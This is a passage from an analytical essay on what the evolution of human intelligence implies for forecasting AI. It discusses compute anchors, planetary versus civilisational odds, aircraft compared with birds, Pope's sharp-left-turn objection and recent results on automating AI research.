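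An error in a growth rate matters more than a similar error in an anchor, because it compounds. Alexander says AI had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. That takes about 22 years with growth of 3.6-fold a year, but 12 years with growth of 10.7-fold. Making the target a thousand times larger adds only three years at the faster rate.

The evolution anchor therefore had little to do with the forecast's success or failure. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and that the dates barely change if one keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a network like a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's figure rather than Cotra's.)

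He also says the forecast was overconfident, since it gave less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Hobbhahn had warned of this overconfidence. Cotra used single values for important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of ranges that would have reflected her uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues found the same problem in calculations about alien civilisations.

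### Comparison with real training runs

In Cotra's estimate, the worms together perform 10^25 FLOP every second. Dividing the computation used to train an AI system by this rate gives the equivalent length of time in the history of animal brains.

| Training run | Computation (FLOP) | Equivalent time for all animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10^23 | A hundredth of a second |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | A quarter of a second |
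| GPT-4 (2023), estimated | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 seconds |
| Largest published estimate as of September 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | Hundreds of millions of years |

The largest of these runs is about fourteen orders of magnitude below the anchor. Later runs have probably been larger. If the biggest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, one in September 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, still almost fourteen orders of magnitude below the anchor.

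The comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the anchor includes every animal whose lineage never led to intelligence, while the figures for AI leave out experiments, failed runs and earlier models. But even if including these multiplied the computation for AI by 1,000, the gap would still be eleven orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt remark that anyone who applied the anchor blindly would expect GPT-4 to be about as capable as the most advanced nematode. Current systems can write programs and prove theorems, so the anchor was an extremely loose upper bound for those abilities. That doesn't tell us how much more computation it would take to match people at everything else. It could take ten times or a billion times as much, and either would still be far below 10^41 FLOP.

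The gap also doesn't show that evolution could have produced intelligence with less computation. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and the computation done by the brains that produced it isn't counted as part of training. The models' designers also knew from the start that intelligence was possible, and they took the idea of a neural network from animals. Training therefore starts with some of evolution's results, which a rerun of evolution would have to produce again.

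The amount of computation used to train a language model is also poor evidence about how often evolution produces intelligence. Suppose that only one planet in a trillion gets from the first neurons to human-level intelligence, because nearly all early nervous systems are biological dead ends. A company on that planet could train a language model with the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP as a company on a planet where intelligence evolves easily. Training with so little computation would be evidence against intelligence being hard to evolve only if it were hard because few algorithms work, since engineers would then have had trouble finding one too.

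## Can the odds of human evolution be compared with the odds of building AI?

Even if human intelligence was a one-in-a-trillion accident, the odds of building a machine with the same abilities could still be better. The odds of evolution are the share of planets where such intelligence evolves, while the odds of building AI are the share of civilisations that succeed in building it.

### Planets and civilisations

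The odds of human evolution are the chance that blind evolution produces human-level intelligence on a planet like Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The odds of building AI are the chance that a civilisation that already exists builds a human-level machine by some date. The odds of building AI therefore apply only to planets where evolution has already produced human-level intelligence.

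Suppose a region of the universe has 10^15 Earth-like planets. The table uses invented rates to show how many civilisations would evolve there and how many would build human-level AI within 200 years of their first computers.

| Share of planets where intelligence evolves | Civilisations | Builders of AI, if 90% succeed | Builders of AI, if 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 |
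| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 900 | 10 |

All four combinations are consistent. In the bottom row, intelligence almost never evolves, but a civilisation that does arise can still have a 90% chance of building AI.

The mistaken argument is tempting because of the rule that connects the two probabilities:

P(a planet produces AI) = P(intelligence evolves) × P(AI is built, given that intelligence evolved)

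A planet picked at random can't be more likely to produce AI than to produce AI's builders. With the lower rate of evolution and the higher rate of success, only 9 planets in 10 trillion ever produce AI. But Earth has already produced the builders, so only the rate of success matters to us.

Bilokon took a different approach, asking whether neural networks or humans would be likely to evolve first. His two probabilities can be compared directly because both concern what evolution produces, but neither is the probability that engineers will succeed in building AI.

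The odds of building AI also depend on the date and on what counts as success. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For automating all labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. The odds of human evolution cover billions of years, so they have no comparable deadline.

### When evolution matters to the forecast

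The two probabilities can still be connected as evidence. If evolution and engineers are searching for the same kind of thing, learning that one search was easy should make us more optimistic about the other. A forecaster's overall credence in AI by some date is

P(AI) = P(AI, if intelligence is non-hard) × P(non-hard) + P(AI, if it is hard) × P(hard)

Suppose she gives AI an 80% chance if intelligence was non-hard for evolution and a 40% chance if it was hard. If she shares the inhabitants' 20% credence that it was non-hard, her overall credence in AI is 48%. If new evidence from biology raised that 20% to 96%, her credence in AI would rise to about 78%. Proof that intelligence was hard would lower her credence in AI only to 40%.

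Another forecaster thinks that engineers have a 90% chance either way, so nothing biologists discover about our origins can change her forecast. Shulman and Bostrom warn that enough optimism about engineers makes the evolutionary argument "otiose", or unnecessary. They don't give numbers, but it follows from the formula that enough pessimism has the same effect, as when someone gives engineers a 5% chance either way.

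So the argument requires both premise (3′), that what is non-hard for evolution is feasible for engineers, and a further premise, that engineers' chances are noticeably worse if intelligence was hard to evolve. Whether their chances are worse depends on why intelligence was hard to evolve.

### Which obstacles do engineers share?

*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) suggests that human-like intelligence could be rare in nature for a reason that has little to do with finding a workable design. The paper relates the chance that a trait evolves to two features of a niche, or way of life. One is how strongly the niche selects for the trait, which depends on how much the trait helps an organism reproduce. The other is the niche's capacity, which determines how many lineages can evolve the trait in parallel. The paper concludes with some confidence that nature has little capacity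 for human-like intelligence, but how strongly lineages converge on it is harder to estimate.

Engineers don't depend on niches, so if intelligence is rare for this reason, they have little to worry about.

| Why intelligence might rarely evolve | Would engineers have the same problem? |
|---|---|
| Few ways of life reward it enough | No, because they can reward it directly |
| Complex cells or nerve cells rarely evolve | Probably not, because computers don't need living cells |
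| Few designs work, and no gradual path leads to them | Yes, though they can search more cleverly |

Only the last row gives a strong reason to expect engineers to struggle. The second row has an exception, since nerve cells might do something important that models of them leave out.

Premise (3′) could also fail in the other direction, if something were easy for evolution but too difficult for engineers. Evolution's advantages included an enormous number of trials, a physically realistic world that it didn't have to build, and bodies that copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom mention the difficulty of building robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild, as animals do.

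That may look like a counterexample to (3′), but it isn't a fair one. Every living thing inherited the ability to reproduce, and its origin may have been a fluke. A fair counterexample would be a trait that evolution produced repeatedly, preferably outside our own ancestry, and that engineers still can't match. (The reverse also happens, since engineers make wheels easily and animals seem never to have evolved them.)

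### Aircraft and birds

Flight meets these conditions. In *Flight Adaptations in Birds, Bats, and Insects*, Tublitz counts four groups of animals that evolved it independently: insects, pterodactyls, birds and bats. He thinks there were so few because flapping flight takes more energy than any other way of moving. None of these animals is our ancestor, so we could have existed without them, and the fact that they evolved flight is good evidence that it is not hard for evolution to produce once animals exist.

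The only known origin of human-level intelligence is in our own lineage, where we were bound to find it however hard it was to evolve. Moravec's comparison with flight therefore can't show that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve. It can only help us judge how engineers fare with a problem whose solution wasn't hard to evolve.

Moravec wrote that people had far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of their first successes. This is clearly true of speed and weight carried. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, tested whether it is true of energy efficiency by comparing two animals with ten machines. It measured both the distance covered per unit of energy, which favours small flyers, and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, which favours large ones. The table shows five of the twelve flyers.

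| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 112 | 1,490 |

The Zephyr outperforms the albatross by a factor of about 40 to 80 on the first measure, but the butterfly outperforms the Zephyr by a factor of roughly 200 on the second.

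The original comparison, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, didn't include the Zephyr. It found the albatross two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the Boeing, on the first measure. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing those results, summarized them as "Evolution mostly won". Adding that one aircraft in 2022 reversed the result on the first measure. AI Impacts calls its evidence weak because the sample is small and none of the flyers was designed or selected only for efficiency.

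A machine can also be useful without being efficient. Taking the middle of each range, the Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross on the first measure, but it could carry a person. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, a satirical essay, mocks the idea that aircraft must match birds at everything before they matter. That criticism is fair for transport, but Shulman and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI covers virtually all domains. By a similar standard, engineers haven't matched the butterfly, which finds its own food, heals and reproduces as well as flying. The history of flight is therefore clearer evidence that engineers can build machines with many of the uses of a mind than that they can build human-level AI in this broad sense.

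Flight is also an uncertain guide to how long AI will take. Moravec first wrote that people could match evolved intelligence "in short order". In his 1978 version, this became "a time span similar to that of other technological accomplishments", which could be almost any length of time. His argument that computing power is the main obstacle gives a more definite schedule.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo defends this kind of reasoning with an imaginary debate from before the first aeroplanes. A forecaster called Shorty predicts when people will fly by estimating when engines will match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A sceptic objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, and that engineers might also have to crash generations of machines. Kokotajlo concludes from data on engines that Shorty would have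 been right.

That is one success, in a technology people choose as an example because it succeeded. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* gives a contemporary's different view of the obstacle. JMC thought the computers of 1976 could already reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. If he was right, knowing when computers would match the brain's power would not tell us when AI will arrive.

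### Pope's objection

Another objection is that training an AI system is too unlike evolution for us to learn much about one from the other. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, raises this objection against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that existing safety methods fail to keep up with. Some AI safety researchers expect such a jump, and argue that something similar happened when human abilities quickly surpassed anything evolution had produced before.

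Pope attributes the human jump to culture. An animal learns throughout its life but passes only its genes to the next generation. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Suppose people began to pass on just one part in 10,000 of what they learned. If each update is worth at least as much as one generation of genetic change, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

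AI developers can't make a similar gain by preserving learning that would otherwise be wasted, because they already put most of their computation into training one large model instead of millions of small ones that they soon delete. Pope therefore calls human evolution "a very bad reference class" for AI training. He argues that if we know what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, we have no reason to consider evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop.

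Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this central claim is false, or at least "strongly overstated". He asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that we would then surely expect something different from AI, so what actually happened must be evidence. Pope's standard, he says, would also rule out most arguments from reference classes. He also thinks that AI systems contributing to AI research would be highly analogous to people improving how they teach one another.

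Pope answered with the rule for Bayes factors. Some general feature of learning systems might make sudden jumps likely, but the human jump is evidence for such a feature only if the jump would have been less probable without it. Pope thinks culture made the jump almost certain with or without the feature, so the Bayes factor is about 1.

The size of their disagreement depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation. Suppose we are 90% sure of it, and that if it is wrong, the jump was certain with the general feature but had only a 10% chance without it. The overall probability of the jump without the feature is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, so the Bayes factor is 1/0.91, or about 1.1. If we are only 50% sure, the factor is about 1.8. Mowshowitz is right that the jump remains some evidence unless Pope's explanation is certain, but it would be weak evidence even for someone with considerable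 doubts. Some doubt is reasonable, since New Caledonian crows also learn from one another and have had no such jump.

Pope and Mowshowitz disagree about how suddenly AI will improve and how safe it will be. Neither applies the dispute to whether engineers can build human-level AI. Pope's reasoning does count against using evolution's timeline to predict AI's, as Moravec did. It does less to weaken the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't require AI training to resemble evolution. Pope allows that the two processes share some causes, but argues that these work differently in each. But if workable algorithms for intelligence are scarce, that would hinder both processes in much the same way, because blind and clever searches both do worse when there is less to find.

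### What existing AI shows about engineers

The record of AI itself is more direct evidence about engineers than birds or worms are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a report by the company that develops the Claude models, describes several recent results:

- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made a program that trains a small AI model run about 52 times faster. A model from May 2025 had averaged a threefold improvement. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
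- Also in April, Anthropic published a test of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance each team could recover. In about a week, two researchers recovered 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work.
- METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, gave Mythos Preview a figure of "at least" 16 hours. This was near the limit of what its tests could measure. The hours are the time that a skilled person would need, and METR's headline figure is for tasks that a model completes only half the time.

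The first two results come from a company testing its own products. The first test had a fixed goal and a clear measure of success. In the second, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and the agents worked for many more hours than the two researchers. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in the models' judgement about which goals to pursue, and that it is unclear whether current training methods could close them.

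People disagree about whether any existing system is human-level, partly because they use different definitions. Sarma and colleagues define it roughly as the ability to do most economically valuable work. A system could do that and still fall short of people in some domains that Shulman and Bostrom's definition includes. Shulman and Bostrom thought AI was unlikely to be uniformly human-level, except perhaps by closely copying a brain, because software was already far better than people in many fields. A machine that meets their definition will therefore probably be far better than people at most things by the time it matches them in its weakest domain. Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AI will arrive.

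Even without an agreed verdict, these results are useful because the selection effect barely affects them. Human civilisation could have existed in 2026 with computers that still couldn't write a program, and we would have been here to observe that failure. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about echolocation, though they wrote long before these systems existed and didn't apply it to AI.

If today's AI systems had a 50% chance of existing by now given that human-level AI is feasible, and a 5% chance given that it isn't, their existence multiplies the odds of feasibility by 10. The factor could be much smaller if current methods are likely to stall before reaching human level, because today's systems would then be more likely to exist even if human-level AI isn't feasible.

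A weaker selection effect could remain. If capable AI usually destroyed its makers soon after they built it, surviving civilisations would tend to be those where AI had progressed slowly. This effect would hide AI successes from observers, so it can't explain away the ones we see. SIA also creates a more exotic connection between our existence and AI, because it favours the view that we are simulated. Shulman and Bostrom point out that advanced AI would make such simulations easier to run, so this reasoning favours AI being feasible whatever its record so far.

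### Why it shows little about evolution's luck

The reverse argument, that the success of AI shows intelligence was easy to evolve, is much weaker. Language models learn from human writing, so they depend on human intelligence having already evolved.

A calculation with three hypotheses shows how much the two conclusions can differ. The calculation doesn't come from any of the sources, and its numbers are invented. The third column is the chance that a civilisation would have AI like ours by this stage.

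| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of AI like today's | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is non-hard to evolve | 20% | 50% | 31% |
| It is hard because nerve cells rarely evolve | 40% | 50% | 63% |
| It is hard because few algorithms work | 40% | 5% | 6% |

Workable algorithms are common on the first two hypotheses, and the credence that they are common rises from 60% to 94%. This is very encouraging for engineers trying to build AI. But the credence that intelligence was not hard to evolve rises only from 20% to 31%, so we should still think that human intelligence probably arose by luck.

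Even this may be too generous, because human data could let a model imitate abilities that engineers couldn't have found on their own. If this raises the chance in the last row from 5% to 25%, the credence that workable algorithms are common rises only to 75%, and the credence in non-hard intelligence to 25%.

A system that reached general intelligence without any human data would be better evidence. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is a limited precedent, since people gave it the rules and a clear definition of winning. If a similar program developed a wide range of human abilities in a simple simulated world, imitation couldn't explain its success, and the result would be strong evidence against the last hypothesis in the table. But it wouldn't help us choose between the first two, because a computer program can't show how often planets evolve nerve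 cells.
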